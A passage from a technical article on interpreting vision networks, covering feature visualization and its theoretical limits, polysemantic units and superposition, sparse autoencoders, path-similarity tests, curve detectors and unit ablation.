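| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Loosening the limit on how fast a function can change, known as its Lipschitz constant, can quickly remove a guarantee about its values. If the activation of the one-pixel unit can rise no faster than x, it must follow a straight line from 0 to 1, and the user can predict every value. If the limit is doubled, f₁ and f₂ are both possible again.

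A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph, which excludes f₂ but not f₁. At medium gray, f₁ is 0 and the straight line from 0 to 1 is at 0.5, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the minimum error for convex functions is a quarter of the range instead of half. If a steeper convex function stays at 0 until x = 0.9, it differs from the straight line by 0.9 there, and the minimum error rises to 0.45.

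### A unit with two pixels

Affine functions are about the simplest functions a unit could compute. With one input, the graph is a straight line, so the minimum and maximum points determine it, but with two inputs those two points are no longer enough to determine the function.

Take a unit that computes

f(x₁, x₂) = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

where a is between 0 and 1. Both weights are positive, so brightening either pixel raises the activation. The best image has both pixels white and gives an activation of 1, and the worst has both black and gives 0, whatever the value of a. Now show the unit an image with only the first pixel white. If a = 0.9 the activation is 0.9, and if a = 0.1 it is 0.1. One unit relies almost entirely on the first pixel and the other almost ignores it, but the user receives the same pictures and the same values for both.

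The image that maximizes an affine unit shows the signs of its weights but not their sizes. For a unit with 150,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, every value in that image is 1 where the weight is positive and 0 where it is negative, even if a handful of pixels produce nearly all of the activation.

Geirhos and colleagues use a different pair of functions, x₁ and 1 − x₂. Both are highest at (1, 0) and lowest at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. In their proof, they also treat a minimum at (0, 0) as enough to recover an affine function completely. The example with a = 0.9 and a = 0.1 shows that it isn't enough. Their result is still true, but the mistake makes it weaker than it could be.

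Erhan and colleagues' best image for a first-layer neuron did show the sizes of its weights, because they fixed the overall size of the image, so brightening one pixel left less brightness for the others. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a regularizer could make affine functions recoverable in the same way. For example, if the optimizer maximizes f(x) − ½(x₁² + x₂²), the best image is (a, 1 − a), which matches the weights exactly. A constraint can therefore reveal information about a unit, but this exact match depends on the unit being affine.

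### How typical are the bad cases?

The theorems are about guarantees. They establish that a misleading unit exists for every decoder, but not how often training produces one.

The table's row for trained networks does little to close this gap, because it requires only that the function be the best possible fit to some distribution of data, and one can invent such a distribution for f₁ or f₂. Someone studying InceptionV1 knows that it was trained on ImageNet, but the theorems do not assume such knowledge.

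Geirhos and colleagues compare their result to the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. They discuss an experiment in which people saw a unit's feature visualizations and then picked which of two photographs activated it strongly. People did better than chance, which is compatible with the theorems because a person's way of reading pictures may happen to suit the units tested. Geirhos and colleagues add that the person would do worse than chance on other units, offsetting this success. The offset matters only if those other units occur in practice.

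Defenders of machine learning have answered the original theorems along these lines. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data are far simpler than data drawn at random from all possibilities, and that neural networks also tend toward simple solutions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) likewise reports that networks do much better than chance when the function they must learn is simple. If training favors simple units, misleading units may be rare.

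Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so simplicity alone does not exclude them. A network with a single hidden neuron can compute f₁ or f₂. They leave open how likely training is to produce such functions, because answering that would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data. They also built networks whose feature visualizations are unrelated to how the networks behave on photographs, with little change in accuracy. These networks show that such a mismatch is possible, but they provide little evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with.

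Measurements on ordinary networks are mixed. Cammarata and colleagues' curve unit was fairly consistent, since its weaker responses were mostly to imperfect curves. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each channel of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to zero in turn and recorded the effect on the network's performance for each of 50,000 photographs. On average, the 15 photographs that activated a channel most accounted for only 0.26 percent of the channel's total effect, and the top tenth accounted for 31 percent. Strong activations do matter more than weak ones, but most of a channel's effect comes from activations well below its maximum. A channel may also respond to different things at those lower levels, which can't be inferred from the maximum. One channel responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to doglike animals at lower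 ones.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether units closer to linear are easier to interpret, as their theory suggested they should be. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started the optimizer from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to be the ones people had found easier to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36). The relationship weakened when they included later steps, and they found no relationship using a second measure of linearity, based on how far the optimizer strayed from a straight path. They acknowledge that this support for the prediction is weak.

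### Adding more pictures

Geirhos and colleagues argue that their theorems still apply when researchers add more optimized images or dataset examples, because two simple functions can share five or ten local maxima and behave very differently near them. For a function of one pixel, each extra example fixes its value at one more point, but the function can still rise or fall between those points.

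This is right if the goal is to predict the activation for every possible image. But nearly all possible images are meaningless noise, and a researcher who wants to know what unit 143 does with photographs can reasonably ignore most of them. Someone may also understand a unit well enough to say that it responds to fur without being able to predict its activation to within a few percent. Geirhos and colleagues recognize that their definition won't match everyone's notion of understanding. Still, a description would be of little use if it couldn't distinguish high activations from low ones on ordinary photographs, and when nothing else is known about a unit, its maximum doesn't guarantee that a description based on it can do so.

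### Where guarantees are possible

Some guarantees become available if engineers build the network differently. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers that multiply two weighted sums of the input together and have no cut-off at zero. Any output of such a layer can be written as

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where the v's are fixed patterns (eigenvectors) and the λ's say how much each one counts (eigenvalues). If λ₁ is the largest and is positive, then v₁ is the best input of a given size, so it plays the part of a feature visualization. The difference is that the remaining patterns and numbers are available too, and together they give the layer's exact output for every input. On small images of handwritten digits, a handful of patterns per digit was enough to keep almost all of the network's accuracy. Pearce and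 colleagues' image networks had only one such layer, however, and the formula does not apply to networks like InceptionV1.

Researchers can also ask for less than a correct prediction on every image. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider how well a unit matches a concept on average, over photographs drawn at random from some source. Suppose that a researcher counts the unit as simply on or off, and measures how often it agrees with the presence of each of k concepts in n photographs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these measurements is within

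√[ln(2k/δ) / 2n]

of the true rate of agreement. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2.3 percentage points. The unit can be any function at all, because the random sample does the work that assumptions about the function would otherwise have to do.

The guarantee covers only photographs from the same source, and a bad explanation can score highly even when the score is measured accurately. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulated cases, the unit is on for 5 percent of images and the concept appears in 0.1 percent. The two agree on 95 percent of images, mostly because the unit is off and the concept is absent, yet fewer than 2 percent of the images that activate the unit contain the concept. Other measures avoid this problem but need more photographs when a concept is rare.

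Feature visualization can supply the concept for such a test. If a picture suggests "fur" before the researcher looks at the random sample, only one concept needs testing, and the margin in the example shrinks to about 1.4 points. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using feature visualization for exploration but not for confirmation, and always alongside other methods. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) follows a similar sequence with photographs, using those that consistently activate a neuron to propose a concept and then checking that concept in a separate step.

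## Units that respond to several unrelated things

A picture can suggest a concept to test, such as fur, but some units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several things that seem unrelated. A well-known example is unit 55 of InceptionV1's layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, according to *Feature Visualization*. Olah and colleagues later described it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

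### Getting several pictures from one unit

Ordinary activation maximization produces a single picture for unit 55, and that picture may not show everything that activates the unit. If the starting noise looks slightly more like a cat than a car, each step tends to make it more catlike, and the finished picture may contain no car at all.

If a unit responds to both cats and cars, its visualization may also blend the two. A channel's activation is averaged over all positions, so a cat's eyes in one corner and a headlight in another both raise it. Even at a single position, a neuron adds up its inputs, so whiskers and shiny metal together may activate it more than either does alone. A viewer could mistake the blend for one strange object.

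Researchers have tried several ways to get more varied pictures. Wei and colleagues clustered a network's activations for the whole training set and optimized an image for the center of each cluster. Nguyen, Yosinski and colleagues started the optimizer from various photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the diversity term that had led them from dogs' heads to fur. It produced several kinds of ball for a unit in layer mixed5a, and cats, foxes and cars for unit 55.

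The diversity term rewards any difference between the pictures, including differences that have nothing to do with the unit. Suppose two optimized images each give an activation of 10, their similarity is 0.9, and the objective subtracts twice the similarity. Adding an irrelevant eye to one image might lower its activation to 9.5 but cut the similarity to 0.6. The objective would lose 0.5 from the lower activation and gain 0.6 from the lower similarity, so the optimizer would add the eye. A researcher can detect this by erasing the eye and running the image through the network again, since the activation would go back up to 10. The cars in unit 55's pictures are not an artifact of this kind, because photographs of cars activate the unit too.

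Olah and colleagues call any unit that responds to different cases "multifaceted", and call it polysemantic only if the cases are unrelated. For example, some units in InceptionV1 respond to dogs' heads facing either left or right, which earlier layers detect separately. These units are multifaceted but not polysemantic, because both cases are dogs' heads.

### What unit 55 might represent

Unit 55 responds to several kinds of input, including photographs of cats and photographs of cars, so its activation is ambiguous. Someone who knows only that the unit's output was 7 cannot tell which kind the network received, even though the photographs themselves are usually unambiguous. In this respect the unit is less like the duck-rabbit, a single image with two readings, than like McGinn's example of the word "bank", whose meaning is usually clear from the surrounding words.

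Unit 55 could be said to represent a disjunction, "cat or car". But the disjunction problem shows that this kind of description is easy to produce, since the causes of any unit's response can be listed. The description would be more informative if later layers treated the unit's response the same way whether a cat or a car caused it. That is plausible for the dogs' heads, because the direction a dog faces does not affect its breed. But a unit that means "cat or car" would be of little use in a network that has to give cats and cars different labels.

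Cats and cars might instead share a property that nobody has named. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) mentions a neuron in a human brain that responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who seem an odd pair unless one knows that they starred together in *Friends*. Olah and colleagues deny that unit 55 responds to such a shared property, because its pictures show eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. This argument holds only if a viewer would recognize the shared property in the pictures. One possibility is two shiny round spots side by side, which appear on both a cat's face and the front of a car, although the cat legs count against this guess. A researcher could test it by drawing such spots on a plain background and covering them up in photographs of cats and cars. If the unit responded to the spots alone and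 stopped responding to the photographs without them, it would be detecting the spots.

The unit might also represent different things depending on which other units are active. The rest of the layer would have to carry enough information to tell the cases apart, and later layers would have to use it. Olah and colleagues found some evidence for this in InceptionV1's weights. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mostly seem to detect other things, especially dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell them apart.

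*PURE* (2024) splits a polysemantic neuron into purer features by identifying the circuit, or set of connected units in earlier layers, behind each response. This approach separated the features better than methods based on the neuron's activations. If different circuits drove unit 55's responses to cats and to cars, that would be evidence against the unit responding to a property they share.

Finally, the unit might represent nothing by itself, because a feature can be a combination of several units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer with two neurons and two features, one on each neuron. If the features were cats and cars, rotating both directions by 45 degrees would give (0.71, 0.71) for cats and (−0.71, 0.71) for cars. The second neuron would then respond equally to both, but the directions would still be at right angles and the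 layer would carry the same information.

An intervention could distinguish this case from one where the neuron's meaning depends on context. If a researcher slightly raised the second neuron's activation for a photograph of a cat, in this case later layers that read these directions would register more evidence of both a cat and a car. If the meaning depended on context, they would register more evidence only of a cat.

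If neurons had no special status, random directions should be just as easy to interpret. *Feature Visualization* reports that Szegedy and colleagues found the two about equally meaningful, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues found neurons interpretable more often. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons. Bereska and Gavves (2024) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that neurons might be special because, unlike other directions, each neuron has functions such as the cut-off at zero applied to it separately. It is therefore too strong to say that single neurons in InceptionV1 never represent anything, although this may be true of unit 55.

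### Three features in two neurons

Olah and colleagues use the term "superposition" for the way InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over dog detectors. More generally, a network uses superposition if it represents more features than a layer has neurons, which means some of the features' directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that very small networks learn to do this and arrange the directions in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

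To see how the triangle works, suppose that a layer has only two neurons and has to keep track of cats, cars and balls. For simplicity, let the neurons output negative numbers as well as positive ones. Each feature gets a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

cat = (0.5, 0.87), car = (0.5, −0.87), ball = (−1, 0)

where 0.87 is short for √3/2, whose square is 0.75. The layer adds up the directions of whatever the image contains. To read off how much cat there is, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the cat direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. Interference is what one feature contributes to another feature's reading. A car contributes

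0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × (−0.87) = 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5

to the reading for cats, and the other pairs give the same number.

| Image contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Ball reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ball | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, the cut-off at zero removes the interference and the readings are exact. With two, this simple method gives each feature half its true strength. With all three, the activations cancel out, and the layer responds as it would to an empty image. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same triangle to store red, green and blue, and find that a dark red gets the same activations as a salmon pink. Two different colors never get the same activations if each contains at most two of the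 three primaries.

Neuron 1 is polysemantic in this example. It outputs 0.5 for either a cat or a car, and the sign of neuron 2 distinguishes the two. If a researcher raises neuron 1 slightly for a photograph of a cat, the cat reading goes up and the car reading stays at zero, so the meaning of neuron 1's activation depends on context. But the image that maximizes neuron 1 contains both a cat and a car, so a feature visualization would blend them even if no photograph in the dataset showed the two together.

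The arrangement is worthwhile only if features are rare. Shi and colleagues calculate this for two features that share a single neuron, where one raises its activation and the other lowers it. If each feature is independently present in 1 percent of images, both appear in 0.01 percent of images. They then cancel out and the network misses both, which gives an average of 0.0002 errors per image. Reserving the neuron for one feature and ignoring the other would give 0.01 errors per image, or 50 times as many.

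*Toy Models of Superposition* leaves open how far its results extend to real networks. Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition, as in the rotated pair of features. Bereska and Gavves mention another proposed cause, that noise during training encourages networks to spread each feature over several neurons as a backup. Unit 55's responses therefore do not establish superposition on their own. The car feature that is spread across dog detectors is better evidence, because the network had already separated that feature before mixing it with others.

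### What sparse autoencoders changed

If features are directions and not neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a long list of them by minimizing

‖v − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where v is the layer's activity for an image, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is that feature's activation, which cannot be negative. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding v, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Some newer SAEs drop the second term and simply allow a fixed number of active features.

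In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1. Cammarata and colleagues had found a family of curve detectors there, each tuned to a different orientation, but with gaps between some of them. Some SAE features were curve detectors that filled several of these gaps, and Gorton confirmed this by testing them on drawings of curves. The SAEs also split up neurons that were hard to describe. One neuron responded to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, and the SAE split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

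Unit 359 of layer mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a higher λ. In these, the double-curve feature was weaker and the two single-curve features were stronger. This fits the suspicion, but it also means that whether the double curve counted as one thing or two depended on a setting the researcher chose. Gorton presents the results as examples, not as a systematic survey.

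Later studies measured the improvement on a larger scale. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined all layers of three vision transformers, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. The researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated neurons and SAE features without knowing which was which. Both groups found the SAE features more interpretable than the neurons at every layer. The researchers then labeled about 6,600 features by hand, including one that responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal.

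*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scored each unit of CLIP for consistency by averaging the similarity of pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. The best neuron in each layer scored 0.01. With one common type of sparse autoencoder, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when there were no more features than neurons, and 1.00 when there were 64 times as many. In a user study, people compared two sets of images that strongly activated different units and chose the set that seemed more focused on one thing. They chose the higher-scoring unit's set 79 percent of the time.

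These scores may exaggerate the difference. The method rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A neuron whose activation varies around some average therefore gives considerable weight to nearly every pair of images, and its score is close to the average similarity of unrelated photographs. That could happen even if its strongest images all showed parrots. SAE features don't have this problem because they are zero for most images. The scores also describe the best units, not typical ones.

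*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) counted the units in DINOv2 that matched a broad category almost perfectly, with a score above 0.99. There were 479 among 491,520 SAE features, 6 among the same number of random directions, and none among the 61,440 original units. SAE features met this standard far more often than random directions did, but fewer than one in a thousand met it.

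### Do the features belong to the network or to the SAE?

SAEs trained on the same network can find different features, which makes those features weaker evidence of what the network represents. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed. They matched features between runs as closely as possible and measured the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average was about 0.5. They suggest that, to a first approximation, half the features survive from one run to the next. But the average would also be 0.5 if every direction had moved by 60 degrees, so it does not show how many survive.

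One type of SAE, designed to be more stable, is restricted to directions that are weighted averages of the network's activity for real images. Its features agreed much better between runs than those of ordinary SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the runs also agreed because they had all started from the same set of directions. On DINOv2's activity for photographs of rabbits, they measured the distance between runs, where 0 means identical. Ordinary SAEs with random starting points were 0.433 apart, and the new type was 0.243 apart. Ordinary SAEs that shared a starting point were only 0.068 apart. On a language model, the new SAEs converged more slowly than ordinary ones when given different starting points. The tests covered only one class of images and one layer of a language model, but they show that agreement between runs is weak evidence of stability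 unless the runs start from different directions.

Instability may be less damaging than it sounds. Shi and colleagues review experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues in which stable features held most of the useful information, and unstable ones fell within groups of directions that did recur. The SAEs seem to have encoded the same information along different axes. If so, a researcher could reasonably claim that the network represents something with the group, but not with any one direction in it.

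An SAE can also make divisions that the network doesn't. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two clusters. Over a wide range of λ, a list of 1,000 features scored better on the SAE's objective than the best list of two. So if a wider SAE splits "fur" into "brown fur" and "white fur", that alone is not evidence that the network makes the distinction. An SAE with too few features tends to make the opposite error and merge things that often occur together.

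Another error, called absorption, is harder to notice. Suppose a network has separate directions for fur and for dogs, and every dog in the dataset is furry. An accurate SAE would use two features for a photograph of a dog. But if an SAE's dog feature also included the fur direction, the SAE could rebuild the same activity with one feature and incur a smaller penalty. The fur feature would then respond to cats and rabbits but not to dogs. Chanin and colleagues found this in a language model, where a feature for words beginning with S did not respond to "short".

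Even a high rate of interpretable features is not conclusive. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with some of the directions frozen at or kept close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, on tests of how well a written description predicted when a feature would be active. They did noticeably worse on some other tests, so training does improve the directions, but it barely raises the interpretability score.

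### Looking beyond the top examples

Researchers usually label SAE features as they label neurons, by looking at whatever activates them most. The labels for the 6,600 transformer features, for example, are based on the images and patches with the highest activations. One of these features, in the first layer of a vision transformer, detects L-shaped corners only when they line up with the network's grid of patches. The top examples would all show corners, so a viewer who relied on them would wrongly expect the feature to respond to every corner.

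Top examples can also suggest a label where there is nothing to find. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated units in the language model BERT, using several collections of text. For one unit, three collections suggested three confident but incompatible descriptions. Shi and colleagues report that annotators saw a pattern in the top sentences for 80 percent of units, but also for 82 percent of random directions. For sentences picked at random, the figure was 14 percent. So the patterns in the top sentences were real, but they were not evidence that the unit was special.

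A label based on a unit's strongest responses can mislead because there are usually far more weaker ones. Suppose that 20 photographs of cats give a unit an activation of 10, and 2,000 photographs of cars give it an activation of 4. The top 20 examples are all cats, so a researcher would label the unit a cat detector. But cars make up 99 percent of the photographs that activate it, and they account for 8,000 of its total activation of 8,200. Oikarinen and Weng's channel for snow and doglike animals is a real example of this kind of mixture.

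To avoid the problem, Gorton divided the range from zero to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and looked at random examples from each. This would reveal the cars but not how common they are, because examples are drawn from every interval regardless of how many photographs fall into it. To find out how often a label is right, a researcher also has to weight each interval by the number of photographs in it. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system that explains neurons in language models, also looks for more than one meaning per neuron. It uncovered hidden meanings, and its explanations matched the neurons' activations better than those of methods that write one description in a single pass.

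However, a unit's weak responses to other things do not always mean that its label is wrong. Under superposition, a feature's reading can include a small contribution from every other feature whose direction partly overlaps with its own. If the cat and car directions had an overlap of 0.2, a photograph of a car would give a cat reading of 0.2 even though nothing in the network treated it as a cat. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that subtracting a suitable constant before the cut-off at zero can remove such interference if few enough features are present at once. If later layers do something similar, the weak responses to cars do not affect them, and "cat detector" could be the right label for the unit.

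## Comparing processing paths and intervening inside networks

A visualization of a unit does not show whether later layers ignore its weak responses, or which earlier units produce its strong ones. Researchers can find out by recording activity throughout the network, or by changing it in one place and seeing what happens to the output.

### Two routes to one unit

Geirhos and colleagues built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but has a feature visualization of a donut. They began with two existing units of InceptionV1, F for feathers and D for donuts. They also trained a small separate classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of the optimization. They then added a unit with the activation

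A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

where k is a number larger than any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The optimizer therefore produces a donut, although donuts in photographs have no effect on the unit.

The classifier classified 99.49 percent of new images correctly. When Geirhos and colleagues built such a circuit for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In another network, ResNet-50, they used no classifier. Optimized images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so they added filters that stay at zero for photographs and dominate at higher activations. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy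 did not change.

Nobody expects ordinary training to produce these circuits, but an unaltered network might still process photographs and visualizations along different paths to the same unit. Geirhos and colleagues designed a test for this.

### The path test

If a visualization of "cat" explains how a network processes photographs of cats, the visualization and the photographs should activate many of the same units in the layers before the "cat" unit, such as units that respond to paws. Geirhos and colleagues tested this for the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit's label specifies what it should respond to. They picked ten labels at random, made ten visualizations for each with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, and left out photographs that the network had mislabeled.

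To compare two images in a given layer, they ranked all the layer's activations for each image and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. This is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. They then put the result on a scale set by photographs:

score = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs with the same label, r_same is the average for two photographs with the same label, and r_diff is the average for two photographs with different labels. Suppose that in some layer two photographs of cats have a correlation of 0.30, a photograph of a cat and one of an airplane have 0.10, and a photograph and a visualization of a cat have 0.12. The score is (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10), or 0.1. Comparing every pair of differently labeled photographs in ImageNet's validation set would have taken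 about 1,800 years, so the study used a sample.

In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0, meaning that photographs of cats had about as much in common with visualizations of cats as with photographs of airplanes or pizza. The score rose in the last third of the network. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Some mismatch is harmless, because a visualization with strange colors would change the activity of early layers even if it showed all the right parts of a cat. But the low scores continued into the middle layers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process photographs.

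That conclusion is broader than the test supports, because the test covered only one network from 2014 and one way of making the pictures. It also covered only output units, although researchers mostly use feature visualization on units whose function they do not already know. A method such as MACO, which gives its pictures the same overall amount of fine detail as photographs, might score higher. Geirhos and colleagues accept that other networks may give different results and recommend running the test on every new method.

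The measure also depends on where things appear in the image. InceptionV1's largest layer has 802,816 activations per image, counting each channel at every position. ImageNet photographs often show one animal near the middle, while a visualization may scatter eyes and fur over the whole image. The visualization could therefore score low even if it activates the same channels as the photographs, because it activates them in different places. Averaging each channel over all positions before ranking would show how much of the mismatch comes from layout.

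An anonymous reviewer asked whether the visualizations scored low only because they are unlike the photographs in ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recalculated the scale with photographs from two other collections. One of these, NINCO, shows only things that have no ImageNet label. Two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing still resembled each other much more than visualizations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. This shows that unfamiliar photographs can activate similar units. But the researchers compared these photographs with one another, not with ImageNet photographs. Comparing paintings of cats with photographs of cats would better address the reviewer's question.

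A high score would not prove that a picture is right. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which all cows stand on grass. If a unit responds only to grass but its visualization shows realistic cows on grass, the picture will still score high. Similar activity also does not prove that the network's output depends on that activity. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a study of methods that score how much each part of an image contributed to an output, measures how closely activations match and uses a separate intervention to test whether the output depends on them.

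### Curve detectors

The ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 are the best case for feature visualization, because researchers have checked their pictures against many other measurements. Each detector responds to curves at a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* separates four things people may mean by calling a unit a curve detector: that curves themselves cause its response, that it responds to many kinds of curve, that it has no second function, and that its family covers every orientation.

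Feature visualization mainly supports the first claim. The pictures showed curves even when Cammarata and colleagues rewarded the optimizer for making them differ from one another. The units are therefore unlikely to respond about equally to something else, as unit 55 does to cats and cars, but they may have a weaker second response. The pictures also contained short lines at right angles to the curve. These may reflect the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces, or they may be a side effect of how earlier layers detect lines. Cammarata and colleagues could not determine which.

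Many of the photographs that most activated unit 379, the one whose images Cammarata sorted by hand, showed clocks, which suggested a different description of the unit. To find out what in a photograph activated it, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight and made a picture of the result. The pictures showed curves, including faint ones in images that Cammarata had labeled as having none. He had looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages, and could not tell whether the faint curves were real. The researchers used feature visualization to make these pictures, so the pictures are not an independent check on that method.

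Drawings were a more independent check because a drawn curve contains no objects such as clocks, and the researchers could set its angle and radius exactly. Some simple drawings raised a unit's activation 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, and the best ones had about the same angle and curvature as the unit's visualization. Color and brightness made little difference. The units also responded weakly to straight edges and sharp corners. The response grew as the researchers gradually rounded the corners into arcs, which suggests that the weak responses are part of detecting curves and not a second function.

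The drawings also showed, as the visualizations had not, that changes in angle or curvature that people can barely see sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues therefore call the detectors fragile, and expect that changing individual pixels would expose worse weaknesses.

To test the claim about orientations, researchers rotated photographs that activated one detector. As its response faded, the detector for the next orientation began to respond. Together the detectors spanned the full circle of orientations, but with gaps between some of them. Gorton later found sparse autoencoder features that filled these gaps.

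Olah and colleagues showed how the units detect curves by examining the weights from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. These weights form a 5 by 5 grid for each pair of units. Where the two units respond most strongly to similar orientations, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later unit responds when the earlier one detects a piece of curve at each point along the arc. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they reduce the response. In the next layer, units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the curve detectors as one would expect, which is evidence about what the network does with them. Olah and colleagues also found many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

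Finally, the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how the detectors work. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the hand-built units approximate the real ones on drawn curves across a range of angles and radii, so the account is complete enough to reproduce most of the behavior it is meant to explain. Matching responses to drawings is a weaker result than showing that the hand-built units can do the same job in the original network. A researcher can test that by replacing the original units with the hand-built ones and measuring how well the network labels photographs.

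Olah and colleagues accept that this evidence does not exclude a rare second function. Still, "curve detector" is a well-supported description, and it agrees with the visualizations. But curves are easy to draw, and the units are only a few layers from the image. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on this family of units and spent months. They say they had understood the basics at first glance. But they chose these units partly because the case looked promising, so their success does not show how often a first glance is right.

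One layer later, unit 406 of mixed4a seems to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues think it is better called a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, though they describe the choice as a judgment call.

### Removing a unit

A unit's wiring suggests how the network uses it, and ablation tests that suggestion. A researcher removes the unit, usually by fixing its output at zero, and measures what the network can no longer do. This helps show whether the unit has the functional role that Freiesleben requires of a representation.

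Early results were discouraging for anyone who hoped to understand networks through units with clear preferences. Ari Morcos and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), measured each unit's class selectivity,

(a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and b is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. Selectivity was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell when they removed a unit. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the more selective channels tended to matter less (a rank correlation of −0.428). Early layers were responsible for most of this relationship, and later layers showed none.

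Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. If a network has 365 classes and removing a unit lowers accuracy on one of them by 50 percentage points, average accuracy falls by only 0.14 points. They removed units one at a time from AlexNet, which they had trained to recognize places. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. When they removed a unit for waterfalls, accuracy on the waterfall class fell by 50 points. More than half the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed.

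With so many classes, the largest drop in accuracy from removing any one unit will be partly due to chance. The match between the damaged classes and what the units seemed to detect is better evidence. In a network trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responded to trade signs on white backgrounds mainly affected ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Zhou and colleagues identified these preferences from photographs with the most active regions highlighted, so the match is evidence for that method, not for optimized images.

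Removing several units does more damage than removing one. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a class. Five removals lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports a similar experiment on a layer with 512 units. The intact network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

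| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
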